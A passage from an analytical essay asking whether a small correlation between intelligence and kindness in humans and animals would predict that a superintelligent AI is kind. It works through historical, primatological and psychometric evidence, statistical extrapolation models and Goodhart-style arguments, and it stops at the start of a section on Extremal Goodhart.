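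However, many of the Allied scientists were on that side because of persecution, not because they had compared the two sides' morals. Hans Bethe lost his post at a German university in 1933 because his mother came from a Jewish family. Fermi left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Their cases suggest that persecution drives away some of a country's best minds, which gives tolerant societies an advantage. But here tolerance attracted intelligent people, whereas Aaronson's argument requires intelligence to lead people to better values.

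The Allied victory was also not clearly a victory for the kinder side. The Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army. Lise Meitner, one of the physicists on Aaronson's list, refused to work on the atomic bomb, but others on the list helped build the bombs that killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of them civilians. The war is also only one case, and industry, oil and geography mattered a great deal to its outcome.

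Aaronson offers only his own impression as evidence that the Nazi scholars were mediocre. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who led the campaign against Einstein's "Jewish physics", were resentful, as he would expect, but both had won the Nobel Prize.

Some of the worst perpetrators of the Holocaust were highly educated. In January 1942 fifteen officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight held doctorates, mostly in law. Several commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews behind the German lines in the Soviet Union, also had doctorates. Otto Rasch, whose unit took part in the murder of more than 33,000 people at Babyn Yar in two days, had two. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, their IQs averaged about 128.

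People in high office tend to be intelligent under any government, and a group of Allied ministers might have scored just as well. So these men don't show that clever Germans were more likely than others to support genocide. To show that, we would need to compare rates of support. The historian Michael Kater found that nearly half of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, compared with about one in ten Germans overall. Doctors didn't always join out of conviction, since membership helped their careers and many gained from the expulsion of their Jewish colleagues. But the high rate does suggest that able and educated people are at least as ready as others to cooperate with a cruel government when it rewards them.

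### Killing among mammals

Species differ in intelligence far more than people or nations do, so a strong link between intelligence and cruelty should be easier to see among species. Gómez and colleagues estimated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, including infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups, for 1,024 species of mammal. The average was 0.3%. They then predicted the share for humans from our place in the evolutionary tree, giving close relatives more weight than distant ones. The prediction was 2%, nearly seven times the average for mammals, because primates as a group kill one another unusually often.

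Primates are also unusually intelligent, but Gómez and colleagues did not test intelligence. They tested social living and the defence of territory, and species with either trait killed more of their own kind. The ranking of species doesn't suggest any simple rule about intelligence. Lethal violence is uncommon among whales, which have large brains, and also among rabbits and hares, which do not. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), which covers the same research, reports that meerkats are the most violent species and that other meerkats cause more than 19% of their deaths. Killings are no doubt harder to observe among whales than among meerkats, so the ranking is only approximate.

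A death rate is also a crude measure of cruelty. An animal that kills a rival's young may not understand the suffering it causes, and two species can have the same rate for different reasons. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, separated several kinds of aggression in 100 wild primate species, including humans. Researchers have seen infanticide in 65% of them, and the killing of adults from other groups in 22%. Species in which adults kill adults of their own group also tend to kill outsiders. But species that often threaten, chase and bite are not clearly more likely to kill.

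Attacking a healthy adult is dangerous, so it helps to plan an ambush and bring enough companions. Majolo and colleagues point out that this takes some intelligence, though they think most non-human primates kill adults when they happen to get an opportunity. If they are right, intelligence removes one obstacle to killing, and more intelligent animals could be more dangerous without being more hostile.

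### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives, have similar brains, but chimpanzees have long been considered violent and bonobos peaceful. Newer evidence supports only part of this contrast.

In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026), Bryon, Roth and colleagues recorded more than 3,000 aggressive acts among 189 apes in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference in aggression between chimpanzees and bonobos, even when they counted only attacks with physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, whereas the sexes were about equal among bonobos, and female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species. Findings from wild apes are mixed. One study found about three times as much aggression among male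 bonobos at one site as among male chimpanzees at another, while a comparison of two other sites found more physical attacks among the chimpanzees.

But chimpanzees also kill one another. The Ngogo chimpanzees of Uganda, the largest known group, began to separate in 2015 and had split permanently by 2018. According to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026), one side then killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants from the other by 2024. Some of the dead had been their killers' companions for years. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, present the split as a form of conflict not previously observed in animals, and it happened without religion or ideology. The Ngogo chimpanzees had also benefited from violence before. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda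 are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that they killed at least 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008, took over some of their land and grew in number. Chimpanzees sometimes kill other apes too. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe two attacks in Gabon that each killed an infant gorilla.

Researchers had no clear case of a bonobo dying from an attack by another group until August 2024. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male attacked a mother from a neighbouring group. Members of the attackers' group were soon carrying her 52-day-old daughter. An adolescent male swung the infant by the arm and dropped her. His mother then carried the infant gently for a day and twice moved the infant's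 head towards her own nipples, though she probably had little or no milk. The infant died, apparently as an unintended result of the attack. The female who carried her for a day seems to have been caring for her, but did not return her to the infant's mother, the only animal that could have fed her.

Chimpanzees and bonobos are similarly intelligent but differ greatly in how often they kill, so something other than intelligence must account for the difference. The usual explanation is that food is more plentiful and more evenly spread where bonobos live, which lets females stay together and join forces against aggressive males.

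### Losing one's temper and planning an attack

Humans are hard to place on a scale from peaceful to violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham resolves this by separating reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned to achieve a goal. According to *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, humans resemble bonobos in having little reactive aggression and chimpanzees in having a lot of proactive aggression. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the two types depend on different connections in the brain, so natural selection can change one without the other. Breeders have produced rats that are high in proactive aggression and low in reactive aggression, the same combination he sees in humans.

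Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, estimates that fights within a group are between a hundred and a thousand times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos. One proposed reason is that species with bigger brains have more self-control, which would support a link between intelligence and kindness. Wrangham objects that this doesn't explain what stopped violent males from having the most offspring. He thinks language did, because it let weaker men plan in secret to kill a bully at little risk to themselves. Over some 300,000 years, such killings would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men and left a calmer population.

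If Wrangham is right, intelligence made humans gentler by letting groups plan the killing of tyrants. The same skills would also let a group massacre its neighbours. He admits the theory is hard to test, since nobody knows when language became good enough for such plots, and he considers eight rival explanations. But tameness clearly doesn't require high intelligence. Breeders of silver foxes produced docile animals by choosing the tamest in each generation, and Wrangham thinks bonobos also became less hot-tempered as they evolved, without any language.

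### How humans treat other animals

For the question about superintelligence, how intelligent beings treat those far less intelligent than themselves may matter more than violence within a species, and humans are the clearest example. Pinker's argument gives animals little protection because it requires a community whose members can affect one another's welfare and follow one another's reasons, and a chicken can't argue with a farmer or retaliate.

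According to figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization, people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, up from about 8 billion in 1961. That is about ten per person, up from between two and three. Most are chickens, and most of those live in crowded sheds. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Few farmers or shoppers want this suffering, but cruelty as defined here includes suffering that people cause with indifference. Intelligence made suffering on this scale possible through breeding, refrigeration and antibiotics. The suffering grew fastest in the decades when test scores were rising and, if Pinker is right, moral concern was widening.

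Humans also protect other species in ways that no other animal does. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Most whaling countries stopped commercial whaling after an international ban took effect in 1986, and the European Union's ban on bare battery cages for hens came into force in 2012. Pinker counts the decline of hunting and of callousness towards laboratory animals among the moral advances of the past half-century. The reformers relied heavily on arguments, such as that an animal's pain matters even if the animal can't reason. So intelligence can lead people to care about creatures that have no power to demand it, though so far this concern has helped far fewer animals than farming has harmed.

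More intelligent people seem slightly more willing to give up meat. Gale and colleagues (2007) followed 8,170 people in Britain and found that the odds of being vegetarian at 30 were 38% higher for each extra SD of IQ at age 10, or about 20% higher after allowing for education and social class. Only 4.5% were vegetarian, so even a 38% increase in the odds raises the chance to only about 6%. Some gave up meat for their health rather than out of concern for animals. An animal's own intelligence also does little to protect it. Pigs do about as well as dogs on some learning tasks, but most people who would be horrified to eat a dog are willing to eat a pig.

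## What would a small correlation predict if it held at any level of intelligence?

Among people, correlations between intelligence and measures of kindness mostly lie between about −0.1 and 0.2, which is too weak to predict much about any one person. But a superintelligence would be far outside the human range. If the true correlation is 0.1 and the same straight-line relation continues at any level of intelligence, would the link still be too weak to matter?

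### A straight line with no end

In the simplest model, both traits follow bell curves, and

kindness = *r* × *x* + √(1 − *r*²) × luck

Here *x* is a mind's intelligence, in SDs above the human average, and "luck" is everything else that affects kindness. Luck also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and an SD of 1, and is independent of intelligence. The factor √(1 − *r*²) keeps the SD of kindness among people at 1, because the variances of the two parts, *r*² and 1 − *r*², add up to 1.

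Minds with intelligence *x* have an average kindness of *rx*, with an SD of √(1 − *r*²) around that average. When *r* = 0.1, this SD is 0.995, so people of equal intelligence differ in kindness almost as much as people in general do.

A mind is kinder than the average person unless bad luck outweighs *rx*. Statisticians write Φ(*z*) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* SDs above its average, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The model then gives

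chance of above-average kindness = Φ(*rx* / √(1 − *r*²))

With *r* = 0.1, the predictions are:

| Intelligence above average | Expected kindness above average | Chance of above-average kindness | Chance of kindness more than 2 SDs below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 0.1 SDs | 54% | 1 in 57 |
| 3 SDs | 0.3 SDs | 62% | 1 in 96 |
| 10 SDs | 1 SD | 84% | 1 in 780 |
| 30 SDs | 3 SDs | 99.9% | 1 in 4 million |

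If a correlation of 0.1 between intelligence and kindness held at any level of intelligence, a mind 30 SDs above average in intelligence would almost certainly be kinder than the average person, because expected kindness would keep rising while the spread around it stayed the same. Nobody would notice the effect among their acquaintances because nearly everyone is within 3 SDs of average intelligence. So the weakness of the human correlation is not, by itself, a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would be kind.

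The prediction is very sensitive to the slope. In the survey of Swedish men, altruism rose by 0.15 SDs per SD of intelligence, while the multi-country study by Falk and colleagues found 0.04. For a mind 10 SDs above average in intelligence, the first slope implies a 94% chance of being kinder than the average person, and the second implies 66%. If the true correlation were −0.1, a mind 30 SDs above average would have a 99.9% chance of being less kind than the average person.

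### What if the slope is uncertain?

Nobody knows the slope exactly. Suppose that our uncertainty about it follows a bell curve with an average of *m* and an SD of *s*. An error in the slope does little harm near the human average, but at intelligence *x* it is multiplied by *x*. Kindness at that level then has an expected value of *mx*, and its variance has two parts: *s*²*x*² from the uncertain slope, and about 1 from luck. So

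chance of above-average kindness ≈ Φ(*mx* / √(1 + *s*²*x*²))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *x* turns it into *m* / √(*s*² + 1/*x*²). As *x* grows, 1/*x*² shrinks towards zero and the chance approaches

Φ(*m* / *s*)

If *m* is positive, the chance that a mind is kind never rises above the probability that the slope is positive, however intelligent the mind is. At extreme intelligence, luck has little effect, so whether a mind is kind depends on whether the slope is positive or negative.

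For each trait, Anglim and colleagues report both the average correlation with intelligence and how much the true correlation seems to vary between studies. Using the first as *m* and the second as *s* gives these limits:

| Trait | Average correlation (*m*) | Spread between studies (*s*) | Limit of the chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion (BFAS) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 84% |
| Honesty-humility (HEXACO) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 69% |
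| Compassion (BFI-2) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Agreeableness as a whole | 0.00 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Tender-mindedness (NEO) | −0.05 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Altruism (NEO) | −0.07 | 0.04 | 4% |

The chance never gets above 84%, even for the most favourable trait. With the BFAS figures for compassion, it is 76% at 10 SDs and 83% at 30 SDs. A known slope of 0.1 would give 84% and 99.9%. The two compassion scales have very different limits, though they are supposed to measure much the same thing. The bottom rows are no more trustworthy than the top one, because the small negative correlations on the NEO may reflect how its statements are worded.

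The chance of extreme callousness changes even more. With a known slope of 0.1, a mind at 30 SDs has a 1 in 4 million chance of being more than 2 SDs below average in compassion. With the uncertain BFAS slope, the chance is about 6%, compared with 2.3% for people in general. As intelligence increases, this second chance first falls to a low of 1.3% at 5 SDs, then rises, passing 2.3% at about 13 SDs and eventually approaching 16%. So an increase in intelligence can raise both the expected level of compassion and the risk of extreme callousness.

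The 84% also doesn't mean that 84 out of every 100 superintelligences would be compassionate. Luck differs from one mind to the next, but minds of the same kind would presumably share a slope. Nearly all of them would be compassionate if that slope were positive, and hardly any would be if it were negative. Building many such minds in the hope that the compassionate ones would outnumber the others would therefore give little protection.

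### Which uncertainty belongs in the formula?

If we use the spread between studies as *s*, we treat a very intelligent mind as if it came from the next study, with a slope drawn from the same bell curve as the earlier ones. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they calculate a prediction interval, which *Birth weight in relation to health and disease in later life* describes as covering the effect one would expect in a new study of the same association. For BFAS compassion, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.31, whereas the confidence interval for the average correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.18. The average is therefore probably positive, but the correlation may well be negative in some groups of people. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses*, which describes methods for comparing effects across countries, likewise notes that when effects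 vary a lot, a notable share can lie in each direction.

A smaller *s* might be justified, because some of the variation between studies probably comes from differences in their tests and samples, not from real differences in how compassion depends on intelligence. If there were only one slope, the relevant uncertainty would be the standard error of the average, 0.038, and the ceiling would rise to Φ(0.10 / 0.038), or 99.6%. However, an AI system is not another group of people, so differences between groups of people are weak evidence of how far its slope might be from theirs. Doubling *s* to 0.20 to allow for this would lower the ceiling to 69%.

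Neural networks have the same problem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) studies a common type of network whose output is made up of straight-line pieces. Far from its training data, such a network continues the last piece, and its confidence climbs towards 100%, as the chance of kindness does when the slope is known. If engineers treat the network's internal weights as uncertain, its confidence levels off below 100%, at a limit set by how uncertain the weights are.

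A ceiling of this kind may still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance from the data instead of the square. Far from the data, the network then becomes as unsure as possible, giving 50% on a yes-or-no question.

For kindness, the variance would grow this way if the slope could drift as intelligence rose. If the slope starts at exactly 0.1 but changes at random by about 0.05 with each further SD of intelligence, the chance of above-average kindness peaks at 78% around 13 SDs above the human average. It drops to 73% at 30 SDs and keeps falling towards 50%, the level at which the human data would provide no guidance.

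### Outcomes that can't rise for ever

Kindness has no upper limit in the model, but many measures of kind behaviour do. According to Elinder and Erixson's working paper, about 17% of Swedish men gave to charity, and the share rose by 7.1 percentage points per SD of intelligence. If that line continued, it would reach 100% at

(100 − 17.3) / 7.1 ≈ 11.6 SDs

and at 30 SDs it would predict that 230% of men give. The smaller slope found between twin brothers, 4.7 points, only delays the problem until between 17 and 18 SDs. The line also fails at the other end. It reaches zero at an IQ of about 63, which is well within the human range.

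For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians usually prefer a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%. The odds of giving are the chance that someone gives divided by the chance that they don't. On this curve, each additional SD of intelligence multiplies those odds by the same number, about 1.67 for the Swedish data. The table compares the straight line with this curve and with another S-shaped curve that levels off at 60%.

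| Intelligence relative to average | Straight line | Logistic curve | Curve that levels off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 SDs | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| 0 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| +2 SDs | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| +5 SDs | 53% | 72% | 53% |
| +10 SDs | 88% | 97% | 60% |
| +12 SDs | 103% | 99% | 60% |
| +30 SDs | 230% | over 99.99% | 60% |

The Swedish figures only partly help to choose between them. Men in the top band, about 2 SDs above average, were more than five times as likely to give as men in the bottom band and more than twice as likely as men in the middle one. The straight line predicts ratios of about 10 and 1.8, so it fits rather badly. Both curves fit well, but at 10 SDs above average one predicts that nearly everyone gives and the other that two in five never do.

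Even a share of 100% would mean only that every man had made at least one gift of about 20 dollars over four years. A measure with such a low threshold can reach its maximum long before people become extraordinarily kind, and it can't register any improvement after that.

### Why the most intelligent person is rarely the kindest

Even if the correlation between intelligence and kindness is fairly strong, the most intelligent person in a group is unlikely to be the kindest. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern simulated groups in which two traits had a correlation of 0.25. The person who came top on one trait also came top on the other about 18% of the time in groups of 10 and 11% of the time in groups of 20, compared with 10% and 5% by chance. In a group of about 190, the correlation would have to be roughly 0.92 for there to be an even chance that the same person came top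 on both.

As a group grows, the chance that its most intelligent member is also its kindest shrinks towards zero for any correlation below 1. Gwern credits Sibuya (1960) with proving, in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, that the extremes of two correlated traits become independent in very large groups.

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, describes the same pattern in sport and business. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best, and the richest people tend to be clever but not the cleverest. The version on the forum LessWrong explains the pattern with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If 10 people are 4 SDs above average in intelligence and around 500 are 3 SDs above, the 10 are probably close to average in conscientiousness, for a total of about 4. But about 11 of the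 500 should be at least 2 SDs above average in conscientiousness, for a total of at least 5. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though more intelligence always helps.

With a correlation of 0.1, the most intelligent person and the kindest would be very different people. Gwern calculates that the most intelligent of 10 billion people would on average be about 6.4 SDs above the mean. That person's expected kindness is only about 0.64 SDs above the mean, and on average about 3.2 billion people would be kinder. The model is symmetrical, so the kindest of the 10 billion has an expected IQ of about 110.

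This doesn't contradict the prediction that a mind at 30 SDs would almost certainly be kinder than average, because the model doesn't predict that it would be the kindest of all. Gwern also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that two traits are unrelated because nobody ranks first in both.

However, the gap between the two traits keeps growing as intelligence rises. With a correlation of 0.1, a mind *x* SDs above average in intelligence has an expected kindness only 0.1*x* SDs above average, a gap of 0.9*x* SDs. At 30 SDs of intelligence, the expected kindness is 3 SDs above average. In a population of 10 billion, about 13 million people would be at least that kind. So even if the linear relationship held perfectly, it would predict that a mind far more intelligent than any human would be about as kind as an unusually kind person. Whether that is kind enough depends on how much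 power the mind has, and on whether people that kind would use such power well.

### What would 30 SDs above average mean?

The model treats 30 SDs of intelligence as a definite distance, like 30 kilometres, but an IQ score records a person's rank. Test publishers set the scale by giving the test to a large sample of people, ranking them and assigning scores that follow a bell curve.

A scale of this kind can't be calibrated beyond the best performer in the sample. In a sample of 2,000, that person would on average be about 3.4 SDs above the mean, an IQ of just over 150, so scores much higher than that are guesses. Testing 10 billion people would extend the scale to about 6.4 SDs, or an IQ of about 197. If intelligence followed a bell curve exactly, only about one person in 10²³ would be at least 10 SDs above average, and only about one in 10¹⁹⁷ would be at least 30 SDs above. Roughly 120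 billion people have ever lived.

Perhaps one could measure a machine's intelligence directly, by what it can do, and then convert the result into human SDs. But the answer depends heavily on the units. Suppose that people solve 20 problems an hour on average, with an SD of 5, and a machine solves 20,000. There are at least two reasonable ways to place it:

- Counting problems, the machine is (20,000 − 20) / 5, or about 4,000 SDs above average.
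- Counting how many times the rate has doubled, as one might if each doubling were equally hard to achieve, the machine is only about 28 SDs above average.

Both scales rank people in the same order and would correlate with kindness about equally well in a human sample. But with a correlation of 0.1, the machine's predicted kindness is 400 SDs above average on the first scale and 2.8 SDs above average on the second. Human data can't show which prediction is right, because the two scales are nearly the same within the human range. A relation that is straight on one scale curves on the other when extended far enough, so saying that the line continues makes a different claim on each scale.

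Ranked against humans, a machine that outperforms everyone on Earth is at least 6.4 SDs above average, but ranks can't show how far above. At 6.4 SDs, a known slope of 0.1 gives a 74% chance of above-average kindness, and the uncertain BFAS slope gives 71%. Justifying a 99.9% chance would require a scale that extends beyond human ranks and a reason to expect kindness to follow a straight line on that scale rather than another.

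## When can a trend be trusted beyond the range where it was measured?

If kindness rises with intelligence along a straight line, a mind 30 standard deviations (SDs) above average would almost certainly be kind. But almost everyone psychologists have tested is within 3 SDs of average, so nine tenths of that line is extrapolation, or prediction outside the measured range. Extrapolation sometimes works very well, and we can say roughly when.

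### Three curves that fit the same people

Suppose that average kindness rises by about 0.1 SDs for each SD of intelligence. With *x* for intelligence in SDs above average, at least three formulas describe such data well:

- a straight line, 0.1*x*
- a curve that levels off, 0.6 × tanh(*x*/6), where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1
- a curve that turns down, 0.1*x* − 0.005(*x*² − 1)

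The table gives the average kindness that each formula predicts, in SDs.

| Intelligence relative to average | Straight line | Levels off | Turns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 SDs | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| +2 SDs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| +10 SDs | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| +20 SDs | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| +30 SDs | 3.00 | 0.60 | −1.50 |

Within 2 SDs of average intelligence, where about 95% of people are, the three predictions of kindness differ by at most 0.03 SDs. At 30 SDs above average, the chance that a mind is kinder than the average person is 99.9% under the straight line, 73% under the curve that levels off and 7% under the curve that turns down.

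A larger study would help only a little. The third curve bends so slightly that researchers would need about 157,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the bend, and the most encouraging estimate for compassion comes from about 3,000. Even if they ruled that curve out, another that starts to bend at 8 SDs would fit data from every human being equally well.

The political scientists King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove a general version of this. Take two models that fit about equally well at the centre of the data, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the steepest slopes they ever reach. Then

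difference between their predictions ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × distance from the centre

because each model can move away from the common starting point by at most its steepest slope times the distance, and at worst they move in opposite directions. For the line and the curve that turns down, the steepest slopes up to 30 SDs are 0.1 and 0.2. The limit is therefore 0.6 SDs at a distance of 2 SDs and 9 SDs at a distance of 30, where the actual gap is about 4.5. The proof concerns how far two models can disagree, and in a given case they may agree a long way out. But nothing in the data forces them to.

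The usual measures of uncertainty don't show whether a trend keeps the same shape beyond the data. A confidence interval around a straight line widens with distance, but its calculation assumes that the line is the right shape. King and Zeng draw a line and a curve that are indistinguishable within the data, but farther out the curve falls outside the line's confidence interval. They also describe a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. Fifty extra years would then add $50,000, which is absurd, but no statistical test would detect the problem. Trying more models doesn't help, because there are no data at that distance to choose between them. According to King and Zeng, better data, better theory or a different question can help.

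### Why radiocarbon dating worked and a rule about wind did not

Radiocarbon dating is a successful extrapolation. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after they die, half of the remaining carbon-14 decays about every 5,700 years. Physicists worked out that rate by counting decays in a laboratory over a short time, and archaeologists now apply it to tens of thousands of years. They can do this partly because they know the mechanism and it works the same way over time. A carbon-14 nucleus is no more likely to decay when it is old than when it is new, and burial doesn't affect its chance of decaying.

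They also had intermediate tests. In 1949 James Arnold and Willard Libby tried the method on objects of known age, including wood from Egyptian tombs about 4,600 years old, and got roughly the right dates. Later tests on tree rings showed that some of the older dates were wrong by more than a thousand years. The decay rate was correct, but the share of carbon-14 in the air had changed over time.

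*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives an example of a trend that fails outside the range where it was measured. Near the ground, wind usually gets stronger with height because friction with the ground slows the lowest air most. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, which is often a kilometre or so deep, friction hardly matters and the relationship changes, so a formula that is exactly right below that height is wrong above it. Someone who had measured wind only on tall masts might expect the trend to continue indefinitely. They could avoid this mistake by understanding why the wind strengthens, or by using a balloon to measure it higher up.

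The best-supported reason for intelligent people to cooperate is that they foresee how a betrayed partner will respond. This reason is like friction, because it would no longer apply to a mind too powerful for anyone to punish. Impartial reasoning, if it motivates people at all, would be more like radioactive decay, because a good argument doesn't lose its force when the reasoner becomes powerful. But the evidence that it motivates people is weak. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether the correlation would hold at very high intelligence, which makes intermediate tests more important, starting with studies of the most intelligent people.

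### What happens at the top of the human range?

The Swedish registers are less help here than their size suggests, because Elinder and Erixson's data group everyone with an IQ above about 126 into one band. If scores follow a bell curve, that band holds about 50,000 men, of whom about 1,700 have an IQ above 145 and about 40 above 160. The steady rise in charitable giving is therefore evidence only about people with IQs up to about 130.

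In *Genetic Studies of Genius* (1925), the psychologist Lewis Terman went further up the scale, collecting data on more than 1,400 children in the top 1% for intelligence. He compared gifted children with unselected ones on tests of trustworthiness and other character traits. According to the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson in *Solace* (2025), the average gifted nine-year-old did as well on these tests as the typical 14-year-old, and the group grew up to have low crime rates and high civic engagement.

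This is encouraging, but Terman's methods weaken it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reports that he found his subjects by asking teachers to name their three brightest pupils and their youngest. Teachers may well think of well-behaved children first. *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (Stanford Magazine, 2000) reports that Terman also helped hundreds of his subjects. One was the future film director Edward Dmytryk, a 14-year-old who had run away from a violent father. Terman intervened when his case was before the Los Angeles juvenile authorities in 1923. Help like this makes a boy less likely to appear in crime statistics, whatever his character.

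The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is much better at separating the very able from the able. Its founders gave the SAT to 12-year-olds. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that a test for much older students leaves room to tell exceptional children apart. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, according to Vanderbilt University (2022). Several hundred of them had scores that only one child in 10,000 reaches, about 3.7 SDs above average.

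Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who run the study, find no threshold above which extra ability stops predicting professional accomplishment, so extrapolating from moderately gifted people to the one in 10,000 would have been right. But patents and professorships don't measure kindness, and the participants' values varied a good deal. Brasher (2019) describes an analysis of nearly 700 gifted adolescents, in which personal values and test scores together predicted the fields in which they were eminent by the age of 50. Great ability had not led them all to care about the same things, although this doesn't show whether they differed in kindness.

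*Personality differences in gifted versus non-gifted individuals* (Ogurlu and Özbey, 2021) provides more direct evidence by combining 13 studies with 3,244 gifted people and 4,732 others. The gifted were 0.17 SDs more agreeable on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.49. If the gifted groups were about 2.3 SDs more intelligent than the others, a slope of 0.1 would predict a difference of 0.23 SDs, and a slope of zero would predict none. Both predictions are well inside the interval, so the result is consistent with either slope.

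The studies disagree strongly. Gifted students were more agreeable than their peers in a Saudi study and an Iranian one, but less agreeable in Serbia and Russia. Dutch adults recruited through Mensa and a similar society were also less agreeable. The true difference seems to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.5, three times the average difference. Ogurlu and Özbey found that none of the factors they checked explained this variation, including age, gender, region and how researchers chose the gifted group.

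Gifted children do better on tests of moral reasoning, but they may not behave more morally. Tirri (2010), in *Combining excellence and ethics*, reviews research with the Defining Issues Test, in which people judge moral dilemmas and weigh the reasons on each side. She warns that gifted students may know the "correct" responses, and that no one can predict their behaviour from their scores. *Issues of Moral Development and Education in Gifted and Talented Youth* (2021) notes that gifted children often grapple with moral questions earlier and more intensely than others. But it concludes that high ability doesn't predict mature moral judgment, and that there is little research on this.

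Tirri's *Comparison of Academically Average and Gifted Students' Self-Rated Ethical Sensitivity* found that gifted Finnish pupils aged about 13 to 16 rated their own ethical skills higher than average pupils rated theirs. The gifted pupils may have been more sensitive to other people's needs, or pupils who are used to getting high marks may also rate themselves highly on ethics.

### A cleverer human or a different kind of mind

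Even if kindness rose steadily with intelligence up to the cleverest person alive, extending the trend to a superintelligent machine would require two assumptions. The first is that the trend continues at much higher intelligence in the same kind of mind, such as a person with a surgically enhanced brain. The second is that it holds in a different kind of mind, without genes, parents or a childhood. The second assumption is needed even for an AI system no cleverer than its users, and studies of gifted people provide no evidence about it.

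The cause of the human correlation determines whether it would survive such a change. Suppose that intelligence has no effect on kindness at all, but that a good childhood raises both:

```
                 +-->  intelligence
 childhood  -----+
                 +-->  kindness
```

To put numbers on it, measure everything in SDs and let the other influences on the two traits be unrelated:

- intelligence = 0.5 × childhood + other influences
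- kindness = 0.2 × childhood + other influences

The correlation between intelligence and kindness is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and it gives correct predictions about people. Someone with an IQ of 115 had, on average, a childhood 0.5 SDs better than usual, and is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 SDs kinder. But among people whose childhoods were equally good, the correlation is zero. Machines have no childhood, so if engineers make one more intelligent by adding processors, they change only the "other influences" on intelligence, and its kindness doesn't change.

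Two traits can rise together because they share a cause, and the trend may then fail when one trait is increased without that cause. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI training. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but someone who then selects for length will get longer answers that are no better. People make the same point with rockets in online debates about the orthogonality thesis. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones, probably because their builders spend more on testing, so the trend doesn't show that an untested rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V would be safe.

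Childhood does seem to affect generosity, as a shared cause would. *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* found that adults gave and helped more if they had attended religious services at 12, but also if they had suffered abuse or felt like outsiders as children. The size and even the direction of these associations varied between countries. The Swedish twin comparison suggests that what brothers share, including upbringing, explains only part of the link between intelligence and giving.

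Biology that all humans have in common needs a different diagram, because something that doesn't vary between people can't make them differ. It can, however, be a condition for intelligence to have any effect:

```
 intelligence  ------+------>  kindness
                     |
       human capacity for sympathy
```

Here kindness = 0.1 × sympathy × intelligence + other influences. If sympathy is 1 for practically every human and 0 for a certain machine, each extra point of intelligence adds 0.1 to kindness in humans and nothing in the machine. Twin studies can't detect that the effect depends on sympathy, because both twins have it. King and Zeng's measure of how far a case lies from the data is also undefined here, because it divides the distance on each variable by that variable's range in the data, which is zero when everyone is alike. Intelligent people with psychopathy are the closest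 comparison, and they lack moral motivation, as the diagram would lead us to expect.

### Extremal Goodhart

AI safety researchers usually name this sort of failure after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A proxy is something people measure or pursue in place of their real goal. A company that makes its AI system more intelligent and counts on kindness to follow is using intelligence as a proxy for kindness.

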